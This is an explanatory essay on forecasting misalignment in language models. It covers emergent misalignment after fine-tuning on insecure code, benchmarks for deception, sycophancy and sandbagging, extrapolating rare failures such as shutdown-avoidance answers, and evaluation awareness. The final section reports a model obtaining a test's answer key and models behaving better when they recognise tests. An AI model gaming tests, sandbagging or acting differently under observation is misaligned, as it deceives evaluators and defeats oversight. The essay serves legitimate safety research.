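An outside auditor would need to take its own random sample of conversations after each release, including the kinds that OpenAI left out. To protect users' privacy, the auditor could work on OpenAI's computers and take away only the totals. Before the release, OpenAI would have to give the auditor its final forecasts and the exact version of the grader, so that the comparison would still be possible if the grader were later improved.

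Checking the grader would be harder. If a fault occurs in 35 of every 100,000 replies, someone who read 10,000 replies would expect to find only three or four. Auditors could estimate false alarms more easily, by reading a sample of the replies the grader flagged. To estimate how many faults it misses, they could mix known examples into the replies it grades and count how many it catches. OpenAI ran a similar test on the monitor for its coding agents, checking 21 real cases that staff had labelled as serious several times each. The monitor correctly flagged the case in 97.6% of these checks. Such a test can only use faults that somebody has already recognised, so auditors would also need to search for new ones with methods that the developer did not design.

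## Predicting misalignment from training data

OpenAI's simulation needs a finished model, so a developer learns about a problem only after paying for training. Other researchers try to forecast misbehaviour earlier, from the training data. A discovery in 2025 showed why this is hard.

### A narrow fault with broad effects

Jan Betley and colleagues were studying whether language models can describe their own habits. They fine-tuned several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and did not mention it. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), when the researchers then asked the model to rate itself, it gave its code 15 out of 100 for security and itself 40 for alignment, so they began asking about other subjects. The model said AI should rule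 the world, and it advised someone fed up with their husband to bake him muffins laced with antifreeze.

The researchers called this emergent misalignment, meaning that fine-tuning on a narrow fault makes a model misbehave in unrelated ways. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to a chosen set of questions about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. On a larger set, the fine-tuned model's rate was 5.9%.

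Small changes to the training data greatly affected how misaligned the model became. Owain Evans, who leads the group that made the discovery, described some of them in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*. When the researchers removed the flaws from the code, the misalignment disappeared. It also mostly disappeared when they kept the flaws but had the user ask for them, for instance to study them in a security class. A forecast based only on the number of flaws would have been the same whether or not the user asked for them, so it would have been wrong in one of the two cases.

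### Whether anyone expected it

Betley and colleagues ran a survey before they published because they expected people to call the result obvious afterwards, as many did. *On Emergent Misalignment* recounts that they gave researchers a long list of possible experimental results that included the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans. Evans told 80,000 Hours that it was only a "little survey", but he also knew of no theory that had predicted the effect.

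The survey asked about surprise, not probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score from it. It is still better evidence than people's memories of what they believed. The commentator Colin Fraser claimed to have predicted the result, but the prediction was only that changing some of a model's preferences would disturb others unpredictably. That was correct, though it would have fitted almost any outcome.

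### An unreliable effect

Later studies found that the effect is harder to reproduce than the first reports suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o and then trained 12 open models on insecure code, using two random seeds for each. Only two models, both very large, became misaligned with both seeds. Three more did so with only one. The misalignment usually appeared late in training, after the model had learned most of the task. In five of the seven misaligned runs, stopping early would have prevented the misalignment, and the model would still have learned at least 90% of the task.

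Seemingly unimportant details of the data can also matter. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, largely because the good and bad examples had answers of different lengths. When the answers were matched for length, the quick cure no longer worked.

The measured rate also depends on the questions, the AI model that judges the answers and the score at which an answer counts as misaligned. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) add in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that two models with similar overall rates can misbehave in very different ways. A forecast therefore has to specify the model, the training method, the kind of misbehaviour and how to measure it.

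### Five thousand questions

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, turned this into AlignmentForecastBench, a set of more than 5,000 forecasting questions. Each question asks for the probability that fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will make a given kind of misbehaviour more common. The questions cover 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of misbehaviour ("failure modes"), including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability).

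Ten of the datasets each teach one fault in one subject, such as sycophancy in business advice. The researchers kept only examples that an AI safety monitor did not flag, so the faults are not obvious. Six datasets contain ordinary questions with correct answers. The other 16 come from two public collections used to train chatbots, and most of these have faulty examples mixed in, making up 10%, 25% or 50% of the total.

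The researchers tested each model before and after fine-tuning with 200 multiple-choice questions for each failure mode. Each question had one misaligned answer, and the model answered it 20 times. The outcome counted as "yes" if the model picked the misaligned answers more often after training, and the increase was both statistically significant and larger than the changes that harmless training caused in the same model.

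Suppose a model picks the sycophantic answer 3% of the time. Fine-tuning it on the six harmless datasets raises this by 0.2 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4. If the researchers set the limit at two standard deviations above the average, the increase must exceed

0.2 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.0 percentage point

A dataset that raises the rate to 4.5% could then count as a "yes", but one that raises it to 3.8% could not. In practice, the number of standard deviations was chosen separately for each model so that harmless training would rarely exceed the limit.

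Excluding the harmless datasets, 15% of the "yes" outcomes were increases of less than one percentage point, so a "yes" does not necessarily mean that the model has become dangerous.

The researchers fitted their forecasting method to results from the 12 weaker models and tested it on the five strongest, using nine datasets that were also left out of the fitting. Developers face a similar task when they have to forecast how a new model will behave from experience with older ones. None of the datasets used for fitting was designed to teach sycophancy or sandbagging, the two faults deliberately included in the test datasets.

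### Four signals

The method uses four numbers, all available before the new model is fine-tuned:

- **Base rate:** how often this failure mode appeared when the researchers fine-tuned the weaker models.
- **Coherence:** how consistently and deliberately the dataset pushes a model towards this failure mode. One AI model samples 100 to 200 of the 1,000 examples and writes a short report. Another reads the report and gives a score from 0 to 100, and the method averages five such scores.
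- **Breadth:** the dataset's highest coherence score for any failure mode. A dataset that strongly teaches one fault usually causes several others.
- **Prior tendency:** how often the model already picks the misaligned answers.

A logistic regression turns these numbers into a probability. It multiplies each signal by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total, z, into a number between 0 and 1:

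z = −1.97 + 0.96 × base rate − 0.50 × coherence + 2.40 × breadth − 0.19 × prior tendency

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

Each signal is measured in standard deviations above its average. If all four are average, z is −1.97 and the forecast is 12%. If coherence and breadth are both one standard deviation above average, the forecast rises to 48%. If the failure mode's base rate is also one standard deviation above average, it rises to 71%.

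The negative weight on coherence may not mean that teaching a fault more consistently makes it less likely to appear. Coherence and breadth are nearly equal in most cases, with a correlation of 0.97, so the regression can give breadth too much weight and offset the excess with a negative weight on coherence. When Chen and colleagues left coherence out, the forecasts were just as good.

### Ranking the cases

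One of the main scores is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" case received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The test had 95 "yes" cases and 331 "no" cases, which makes 31,445 pairs. The combined method scored 0.801, so it ranked about 25,200 of them correctly.

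The researchers also asked 17 frontier models for forecasts, giving them 100 examples from the dataset and a description of the model and the failure mode. Their forecasts scored between 0.48 and 0.65. Forecasting the base rate of each failure mode, with no information about the dataset, scored 0.713. Like Finley's tornado forecasts, the models' forecasts did worse than a simple baseline.

But this baseline gives every dataset the same forecast for deception, so it cannot help a developer choose between two datasets. In comparisons limited to cases with the same failure mode, the base rate scored exactly 0.5 and the combined method scored 0.79, so reading the data does help.

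Results from other models help too. When three of the frontier models were shown what the same dataset had done to weaker models, their scores rose from 0.57–0.64 to 0.72–0.76. Most of the gain came from the first weaker model's results. A developer could get this information with fairly little compute by fine-tuning one small model before a large one.

Models were poor at forecasting their own changes, with an AUROC of 0.448, where chance is 0.5. *Training model to predict its own generalization* reports that models trained for this task did better, but only on the less surprising cases.

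### Skill and calibration

The AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so halving every probability would not change it. The Brier score also measures whether the probabilities are right. The combined method had a Brier score of 0.134.

The outcome was "yes" in 95 of 426 test cases, or 22.3%. Someone who gave that probability every time would have a Brier score of 0.223 × 0.777, or 0.173, so the method's skill is

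1 − 0.134 ÷ 0.173 = 0.23

Nobody could have known the exact base rate of the test cases in advance, but using the rate from the fitting cases, 24.6%, hardly changes the answer.

The choice of baseline matters much more. Chen and colleagues include several, and the skill against each works out as follows:

| Baseline | Baseline's Brier score | Skill of the combined method |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.250 | 0.46 |
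| Always "no" | 0.223 | 0.40 |
| Overall base rate | 0.173 | 0.23 |
| Base rate of each failure mode | 0.153 | 0.12 |

The last row is the fairest test, because a developer with records from older models would know these rates. Even the skill of 0.12 may be slightly too high. The paper gives two different Brier scores, 0.134 and 0.140, for a version of the method fitted to slightly less data, and the higher score would reduce the skill to 0.08.

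A Brier score can improve without any gain in skill. When the researchers counted only increases of more than two percentage points, the method's score improved from 0.134 to 0.118, but its skill against the overall base rate stayed at 0.23. The threshold left fewer "yes" cases, which made the outcomes easier to predict.

The researchers also gave the four signals to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and let it decide how to combine them. It ranked the cases almost as well as the logistic regression, with an AUROC of 0.785. But its probabilities were far enough off that its Brier score, 0.206, was worse than that of forecasting the overall base rate every time, which amounts to a skill of −0.19.

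A forecaster could correct such probabilities using past outcomes, as with the poorly calibrated European rain forecasts. The logistic regression was trained on 2,336 past cases. GPT-5.6 Sol was also given 100 examples from the dataset, but its only information about how earlier fine-tuning had turned out was the failure mode's base rate.

### Few models and few datasets

The 426 test cases come from only 27 combinations of model and dataset, so they are far from independent. A forecaster that misjudges one dataset can get up to 16 answers wrong for each model trained on that dataset. When the researchers repeated the analysis with 200 random choices of test models and datasets, the AUROC varied from 0.71 to 0.90. The method beat guessing every time, but its score depends a good deal on which cases are in the test.

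The random seed may also matter. The researchers simulated having each model answer every question more or fewer than 20 times, and few outcomes changed. The simulation does not show whether retraining a model would change its result, as it did for three of the models in Schreiber and Goldstein's study.

The method also uses little information about the model it is forecasting. For a given dataset and failure mode, the only input that differs between models is the prior tendency, which has a small weight. The forecast is therefore mostly a judgement of how hazardous the dataset is, like a regional forecast that gives every town nearly the same chance of rain. Yet in the researchers' analysis, up to 40% of the variation in outcomes came from how particular models reacted to particular datasets, although some of that is probably noise.

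### Multiple choice and real conversations

A model that picks a sycophantic answer from a list may not flatter users in conversation. Chen and colleagues did not score their forecasts against open-ended behaviour, but they did test a practical use of them. They used the forecasts to help an AI classifier look for harmful examples among 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a public training collection, and the classifier removed 244.

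On the multiple-choice questions, all four models in the main comparison were less misaligned after training on the filtered set than on the full set, but for three of them the difference was under 0.3 percentage points. For GPT-4.1, removing 244 examples at random worked better than filtering. Filtering helped more when the researchers had deliberately mixed in sycophantic examples, reducing the added misalignment by 26% in one model and 59% in another.

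They then had another AI model hold conversations of up to 30 turns with versions of GPT-4.1 and rate how concerning their behaviour was, from 1 to 10. The average rating was 2.82 before fine-tuning, 2.95 after training on all the conversations and 2.91 after training on the filtered ones. The difference between the last two is too small to distinguish from chance. Because UltraChat contains little misalignment to remove, this result is weak evidence against the forecasts, but it is not good evidence for them either. A direct test would be to have such conversations with every fine-tuned model in the benchmark and score the forecasts against the results.

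Each dataset in the benchmark has about 1,000 examples, and the models learn by imitating them. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task and receives a score. Evans told 80,000 Hours that researchers at Anthropic had produced emergent misalignment this way, when a model learned to cheat on programming tasks. No one could have found the cheating by reading examples beforehand, because the model discovered it during training.

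### Closest to the statistical forecasts of the 1950s

The method most resembles the weighted sums of weather readings that some meteorologists used in the 1950s. The AI model that reads the dataset works more like FitzRoy, judging from signs that have preceded trouble. Neither part uses a law for how training data change a model. The verification is much more modern, with probabilities, a proper score, several baselines, and test cases kept separate from the start.

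More data of the same kind would probably not help much, because the AUROC levelled off after about 1,000 past cases. More flexible formulas did slightly worse on the stronger models. Better forecasts will probably need new signals, especially about how a particular model learns. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) look for such signals in the model's internal activity.

A tested explanation of emergent misalignment could also help forecasters see when their rules will fail, just as the westward movement of weather in the tropics explains why a red evening sky is a poor sign of fair weather there. Domingues and colleagues describe three competing explanations. Fine-tuning may strengthen a bad character the model had already learned to imitate, the model may respond to the intentions implied by the examples, or the cause may lie in the training process itself. The evidence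 for each comes from different models and datasets, so nobody has yet tested them against one another. Their supporters could do so by forecasting the same unseen cases and comparing Brier scores.

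## Extrapolating to rare failures and the search for underlying laws

Forecasts from training data concern faults that become common enough to measure, but developers also have to worry about failures too rare to appear in any test. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that people use language models so much that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent in deployment.

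### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a developer tries 3,000 prompts and finds no failures. If the model fails at a rate p, the chance of N clean results in a row is (1 − p)^N. The highest rate that remains plausible, by the usual 95% standard, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/N

For 3,000 prompts, 3/N is 1 in 1,000. If a million people each have one conversation a day with the model, it could fail 1,000 times a day and still be consistent with the test result.

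The true rate may be much lower, or zero. But if it is 1 in 20,000, the test had an 86% chance of finding no failures, and the million users will still see about 50 on the first day.

Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in a million would take three million answers without a failure. Even that might not be enough, since people send language models billions of queries a day, and each billion could still produce up to 1,000 failures. This calculation also assumes that the test prompts are independent and resemble real use. A hundred questions, each asked in 30 wordings, are weaker evidence than 3,000 separate questions.

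### Measuring how close each prompt came

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), a study led by the AI company Anthropic, Jones, Tong and colleagues get more information from a test in which no bad behaviour appears. They estimate each prompt's chance of producing the behaviour, even if the model's first answer was harmless.

These chances are often small but not zero. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, choosing the most likely word at each step, it gave a harmful answer to only 1.6% of them. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

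Jones and colleagues then extrapolate from the riskiest prompts in the test. They convert each prompt's chance p into a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

According to extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, the highest values in large samples usually follow one of three patterns. The researchers assume the one called the Gumbel distribution, in which the highest score among n prompts rises in a straight line with the logarithm of n:

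highest score ≈ A + B × ln n

They find A and B by fitting a line to the ten highest scores in the test. In terms of the original chances, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies ln p by the same factor. In this invented example the factor is 2/3:

| Number of prompts | Chance of failure for the riskiest prompt |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
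| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1 in 15 |

If the developer sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 test prompts, they would probably see no failures. But among a million prompts, they should expect one prompt that leads to a failure about once in every 15 attempts.

### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main test, an AI model wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous substances, meant to extract information about making or handling it. The researchers chose one harmful sentence per substance and calculated how likely four Claude models were to produce it in response to each prompt. A model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so they didn't have to sample responses repeatedly. They then used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how likely the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts was to produce the sentence.

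Of the forecasts that used 900 prompts to predict results for 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings the figure was 72%, but the average error, calculated on logarithms, was a factor of about 50. The remaining 28% must therefore have been wrong by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk, which is the more dangerous mistake here, 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method.

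In a smaller test, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked them for useful instructions. They compared the Gumbel forecasts with something like a persistence forecast, based on the assumption that the riskiest prompt in deployment would be no worse than the riskiest one already tested. That forecast was wrong by a factor of about 3 on average, while the Gumbel forecasts were wrong by a factor of about 1.5.

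Jones and colleagues also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as those for a medical or sales assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one answer involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Their method's forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer had an average error of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve. The advantage was much smaller in the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the test had made the misaligned answer the more likely one. The errors there were 0.14 and 0.18.

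The researchers acknowledge several weaknesses. The forecasts depend entirely on the ten highest scores, which vary from one test to another, and come with no estimate of their uncertainty. The simulated deployments were at most about a thousand times larger than the tests, while a real one could be a million times larger. The test prompts also came from the same source as the simulated deployment prompts, whereas real users change what they ask, and attackers adapt to the model.

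That last assumption may be the most fragile. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, without trying to trick the model, could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

### Cheaper ways to count rare failures

Estimating a chance of 1 in 10,000 by asking the same question repeatedly takes tens of thousands of answers. Angell and colleagues reduce this by sampling from an altered copy of the model that misbehaves more often, then correcting for the alteration. Suppose the copy gives a harmful answer 10% of the time, and each such answer is 1,000 times less likely from the real model. Among 500 answers from the copy, about 50 will be harmful. Each counts as only 1/1,000 of a failure, so the estimate for the real model is

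50 × 0.001 ÷ 500 = 0.0001

This matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The method in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) doesn't need an altered copy. It pauses the model during writing and shifts the sampling towards unfinished answers that seem likely to end in failure.

Another approach divides a rare event into a series of more common steps. If one prompt in ten produces a fairly bad answer, and one in ten of those produces a worse one, four such steps reach an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used this method to estimate how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers, in some cases with only 200 evaluations. But their estimates varied substantially with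 how the prompts were generated, and they caution against treating the estimates as rates in deployment. They also note that OpenAI's deployment simulation loses precision when a behaviour is sufficiently rare.

Such estimates are also hard to score, because the Brier score barely distinguishes one tiny probability from another and the log score can be infinite. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a family of proper scores for probabilities between about 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. These scores stay finite when the forecast is zero, and researchers can choose to penalise underestimates more heavily.

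### A pattern without a mechanism

Hydrologists estimate the size of a hundred-year flood much as Jones and colleagues forecast rare failures. They fit a curve to the highest water level of each year and extend it beyond the record. They need no theory of rainfall, but they must assume that the river will keep behaving as it has. If somebody builds a dam or paves over the valley, the old curve no longer applies, and hydrologists can't tell this from the curve alone.

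*Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, Anthropic's summary of the study, compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and using the pattern to predict how cold it is further down. But in summer, many lakes have a layer where the temperature falls steeply, and extending that fall would wrongly predict ice at the bottom. The deep water usually stays near 4°C because fresh water is densest at that temperature and sinks, so someone who knows this can tell where the pattern must stop.

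Jones and colleagues have no comparable reason to expect their straight line to continue. They justify the extrapolation by saying that searching through more prompts is a little like training a model for longer, and they suggest testing the other extreme-value patterns in future work. The method is still useful to a developer who has nothing better, just as flood curves are useful to people who build bridges.

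### Equations of motion for training

Bjerknes could list the equations of the atmosphere long before anyone could solve them. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that AI researchers also have their "equations of motion". In the simplest form of training, each step changes the weights according to

new weights = old weights − η × slope of the loss

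The loss measures the model's error on its training task, and η (eta), the learning rate, sets the size of each step. Researchers can record every weight at every step.

However, working through these equations is the same as training the model, so they give no advance warning. Alignment researchers need a calculation that takes much less computation than training, just as weather forecasters needed a computer that could calculate the weather before it happened. The calculation also has to predict something researchers care about. The equations of the atmosphere give temperature and wind, but those of training give billions of weights, and nobody can simply read off from them whether the model will deceive its users.

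### Laws of prediction error

The best-known regularities in AI, called scaling laws, concern the loss. Within a family of similar models, the loss falls as a power of the computing power used in training:

loss ≈ A × compute^(−α)

Similar laws hold for dataset size and model size. If α were 0.05, ten times as much compute would reduce the loss by 11%, and a hundred times as much by 21%. A developer can fit the curve to small models and forecast the loss of a large one before paying to train it.

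Simon and colleagues compare such findings to Kepler's laws of planetary motion, which astronomers used before Newton explained them. Several teams have proposed explanations for scaling laws, but no theory can yet reliably predict α from the data and the model's design.

Theory has done better with some of the settings that developers choose. One method scales a network so that the best learning rate stays nearly the same as the network gets wider. Developers can therefore find that rate on a small, cheap model and use it for a large one, and they can check the forecast that it will still be close to the best.

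Another result gives a limit on the size of training steps. In a simple valley with curvature s, each step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηs. If η is 0.01 and s is 150, the factor is −0.5, so the weights overshoot the bottom but end up closer to it. If s is 250, the factor is −1.5 and the overshoots grow. The boundary is s = 2/η, which is 200 here. In experiments that used all the training data at every step, the curvature rose to about 2/η and then hovered there, and theorists can now explain much of why it stops rising. Early weather models had a similar limit on their time steps.

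Singular learning theory, which builds on the work of the statistician Sumio Watanabe, starts from the fact that many different settings of the weights can produce the same behaviour. For an idealised learner that has seen n examples, it ranks possible solutions by approximately

n × loss + λ × ln n

where a smaller total is better and λ (lambda) measures the solution's effective complexity. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.11 and a λ of 10, while a complex one has a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 30. The learner prefers the simple solution until it has seen about 20,000 examples, then switches to the complex one. Researchers hope to explain sudden changes during training in this way. In their brief account of this programme, Simon and colleagues describe its aims and mention no successful forecasts. The formula also describes an ideal statistical learner, and real training may not follow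 it.

Other researchers predict the course of training from records of past runs, much as learned weather models use records of past weather. *Meta Models* (2026) forecasts the overall size of the weights and of the changes to them, using only a model's configuration and how far training has progressed. In two held-out runs, the forecasts followed the general rise and fall but missed individual spikes.

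None of these laws describes a model's aims or how it behaves towards its users. The loss is an average over many predictions, so deception in one conversation out of 10,000 would hardly affect it. A lower loss might not even indicate better behaviour, since a model that predicts text better also predicts dishonest text better.

### Forecasts from a model's internals

Some researchers try to predict behaviour more directly, by examining how a model's internal activity responds to data before the model is trained on it. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang and colleagues used datasets that seemed unrelated to the preferences models learned from them. One dataset made a model more likely to name the panda as its favourite animal. People and AI models had filtered out any visible connection to pandas, so a forecaster could not have predicted this just by reading the examples.

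The researchers ran the examples through the untrained model and averaged its internal activity. They then added this average, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the model's activity while it answered questions about its favourites. These are the results for Qwen3-14B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba:

| Answer | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
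| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two forecasts are good. The third has the right direction but misses most of the change, and the fourth has the wrong direction. New York also almost disappeared from the answers after training on ordinary data, so the effect the method missed was probably not specific to the biased examples.

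The average error is 40.5 percentage points, compared with 46.0 for a forecast of no change. That is a skill of only 0.12, and even this overstates the skill because the researchers tried several strengths and reported the best result. To make a real forecast, they would have to choose the strength using some datasets and test it on others.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, had more success with preference data, pairs of answers with one marked as better. They used a second network to break a model's internal activity into recognisable features, such as refusing a request. If a feature is stronger in the preferred answers than in the rejected answers, the model should show more of it after training.

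The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how much dataset-wide features changed (an R² of 0.9), and 58% for features tied to particular kinds of prompt. The method also showed that a widely used public dataset rewarded answers that complied with unsafe requests. Standard tests confirmed that models refused fewer harmful requests after training on it.

This is one of the clearest cases where researchers used a model's internals to make a prediction about safety that later proved right. But they measured the changes on prompts from the same dataset, so the high correlation is weak evidence about unfamiliar situations. They also chose some of the most striking behaviours to report, and did not say how many predictions were right or wrong overall.

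In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tried a harder task, predicting how training a model on one value would change its support for others. They took 66 values from the document that Anthropic uses to describe how its Claude models should behave. They trained four open models on 49 of these values, one at a time, and measured how much each model's support for the other values changed. Predictions based on written descriptions of the values had a rank correlation of 0.05 with the measured changes, while the best methods based on the models' internal activity reached 0.45.

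Their measure could not have scored above about 0.89, because it gives each pair of values a single similarity, even though training on one may affect the other more than the reverse. The methods therefore explain some of the variation but leave most of it unexplained. Different models had very similar internal maps of which values belong together, with an average correlation of 0.84, which is a promising sign for theory.

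*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) tests ways to train models not to be swayed by cues in a prompt, such as a suggested answer. The researchers timestamped their predictions and then published each one with its outcome, a practice that would improve all this work. Three of their first four predictions failed, including one that every method would at least halve the trained cue's influence. The prediction that held was about where in the network the changes would occur.

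### Whether a usable theory is coming

Simon and colleagues are confident that a theory of learning will emerge. They argue that deep learning has been successful for only a short time, that experiments are unusually easy to run, and that different networks often develop similar internal representations. They answer critics who point to decades without a theory by arguing that major sciences have usually taken that long to develop. They hope the theory will eventually give AI safety work a rigorous foundation.

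But Simon and colleagues expect that building up to large language models will take considerable time. They also divide the study of AI into a physics of learning, a biology of the mechanisms inside trained networks, and a psychology of capabilities, personality and goals. Alignment researchers mostly want answers about the psychology, which is furthest from the proposed theory. The theory could therefore achieve its intended aims without providing the science of how AI systems think that Soares calls for.

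*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) describes a more basic obstacle. For any condition that holds throughout training but not in deployment, we can define "saferous" to mean safe while the condition holds and dangerous otherwise. Every safe answer in the training data is also saferous, so we cannot tell from the data which of the two the model has learned.

Prediction may still be possible, because training does not choose at random among all the rules that fit the data. Many researchers believe that it tends to produce simple ones, and "safe" is simpler than "saferous". But according to Simon and colleagues, theorists have described this tendency precisely only in very specific settings. The simplest rule may also differ from the one developers want. If people reward answers that look honest to them, "say what looks honest" fits the training data at least as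 well as "be honest". To predict which rule a model will learn, researchers would need to know what counts as simple for that network, and they do not yet have a theory of that.

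## AI systems that recognise tests and are changed after a bad forecast

A model that has learned to be safe only under certain conditions will pass every test that meets them, and one possible condition is that somebody is testing it. The atmosphere cannot learn to behave differently when it is tested. It also stays the same after a bad forecast, whereas a developer can retrain a model or decide not to release it.

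### How easily a model recognises a test

Williams and colleagues measured how well GPT-5.2 could recognise tests. They showed complete conversations to a fresh copy of the model and asked whether each came from ordinary use or from a test. Separate monitors searched the reasoning behind the original answers for statements that the model was taking an alignment test, and for "metagaming", which is reasoning about how somebody oversees or grades its work. These are some of the results:

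| Source of the conversations | Classed as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| OpenAI's deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (secretly pursuing other aims) | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench, a public coding test | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
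| AIME, a mathematics contest | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

The first column shows how well the model can recognise tests when asked, not whether it does so unprompted while it works. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations the model mistook for tests came from users who were trying out its abilities or wanted help with schoolwork.

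Suppose a model deceives users in 1% of the conversations it takes to be real and never in those it takes to be tests. With the recognition rates in the first column, it would deceive users in about 0.95% of real conversations. In the scheming tests, it would take only one conversation in 10,000 to be real, so the measured rate of deception would be about one in a million. A forecast based on these tests would be too low by a factor of more than 9,000, while one based on the simulation would be almost exactly right. GPT-5.2 may not have behaved this way, but the traditional tests could not have ruled it out.

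According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned tests in 10–15% of audits, up from 1–3% for earlier Anthropic models. Anthropic reported a further significant rise for Claude Sonnet 5.

Counting these remarks can miss a model that recognises a test silently. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for recognition in the internal activity of six open models. They measured how this activity differed between prompts announcing a real user and prompts announcing an AI evaluator. In every model, the difference helped separate real conversations from test questions, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of recognition, and the internal signal hardly predicted which answers did show it. Some of the signal may reflect the different format of test questions.

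The number of remarks counted also depends heavily on the judge's instructions. An AI judge using a four-point scale found signs of recognition in about 3–6% of answers from fine-tuned versions of Olmo 3, one of the open models. When Heidari and colleagues asked for a score from 0 to 100 instead, 57–67% of the answers scored above zero.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model might recognise a test and still behave as it would have otherwise. To find out whether recognising the test affects its behaviour, researchers have to change what the model believes about its situation and keep everything else the same.

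*Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, describes a simple experiment of this kind. The researchers added a sentence to each prompt saying that it was part of an evaluation, which greatly reduced the bias in almost all the models shown. However, such an announcement is a much stronger clue than most tests contain, and without it most of the models showed little sign of recognising the test. The result shows that models can behave better when they know they are being tested, but it doesn't establish how misleading ordinary tests are.

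The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes the opposite experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers suppressed features of the model's internal activity that had grown stronger during alignment training. When they suppressed one connected with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests much less and misbehaved more. We would expect this if recognising tests had made the model behave well, but suppressing a feature can disturb a model in other ways too. When Heidari and colleagues altered one model's activity strongly enough, it returned empty answers.

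The effect of test awareness on behaviour differs between models. *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* reports that strengthening or weakening this awareness significantly changed safety behaviour in several open models. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the direction of the change also varied. Heidari and colleagues call the evidence mixed. They cite Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, who found that openly stated awareness had little effect on benchmark results in open models, and Schoen and colleagues, who found that reasoning about being tested made covert misbehaviour less common.

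Tests of ability can also be distorted when a model recognises them. Heidari and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6, after failing to find answers by searching, worked out which test it was taking and obtained the answer key. It did this on two of 1,266 questions and tried but failed on 16 more.

If models always mentioned a test when they recognised one, forecasters could correct for it by excluding those answers. Suppose that a model mentions the test in 200 of 1,000 test answers, and that two of those 200 are deceptive, as are 16 of the other 800. The overall rate is 1.8%, but the better forecast for real use would be 16/800, or 2%. If the model also recognised the test in 400 of the 800 without mentioning it, and four of those answers were deceptive (the same 1% rate as when it mentioned the test), then the remaining 400 would include 12 deceptive answers, and the right forecast would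 be 3%.

Models can recognise a test without saying so, at least when they have been trained to behave differently in tests. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, used models trained to add optional labels called type hints to computer code more often in tests than in real use. The researchers resampled one model's reasoning until no detectable mention of a test remained. It still used type hints 7 percentage points more often in tests, and the gap in a second model was 65 points.
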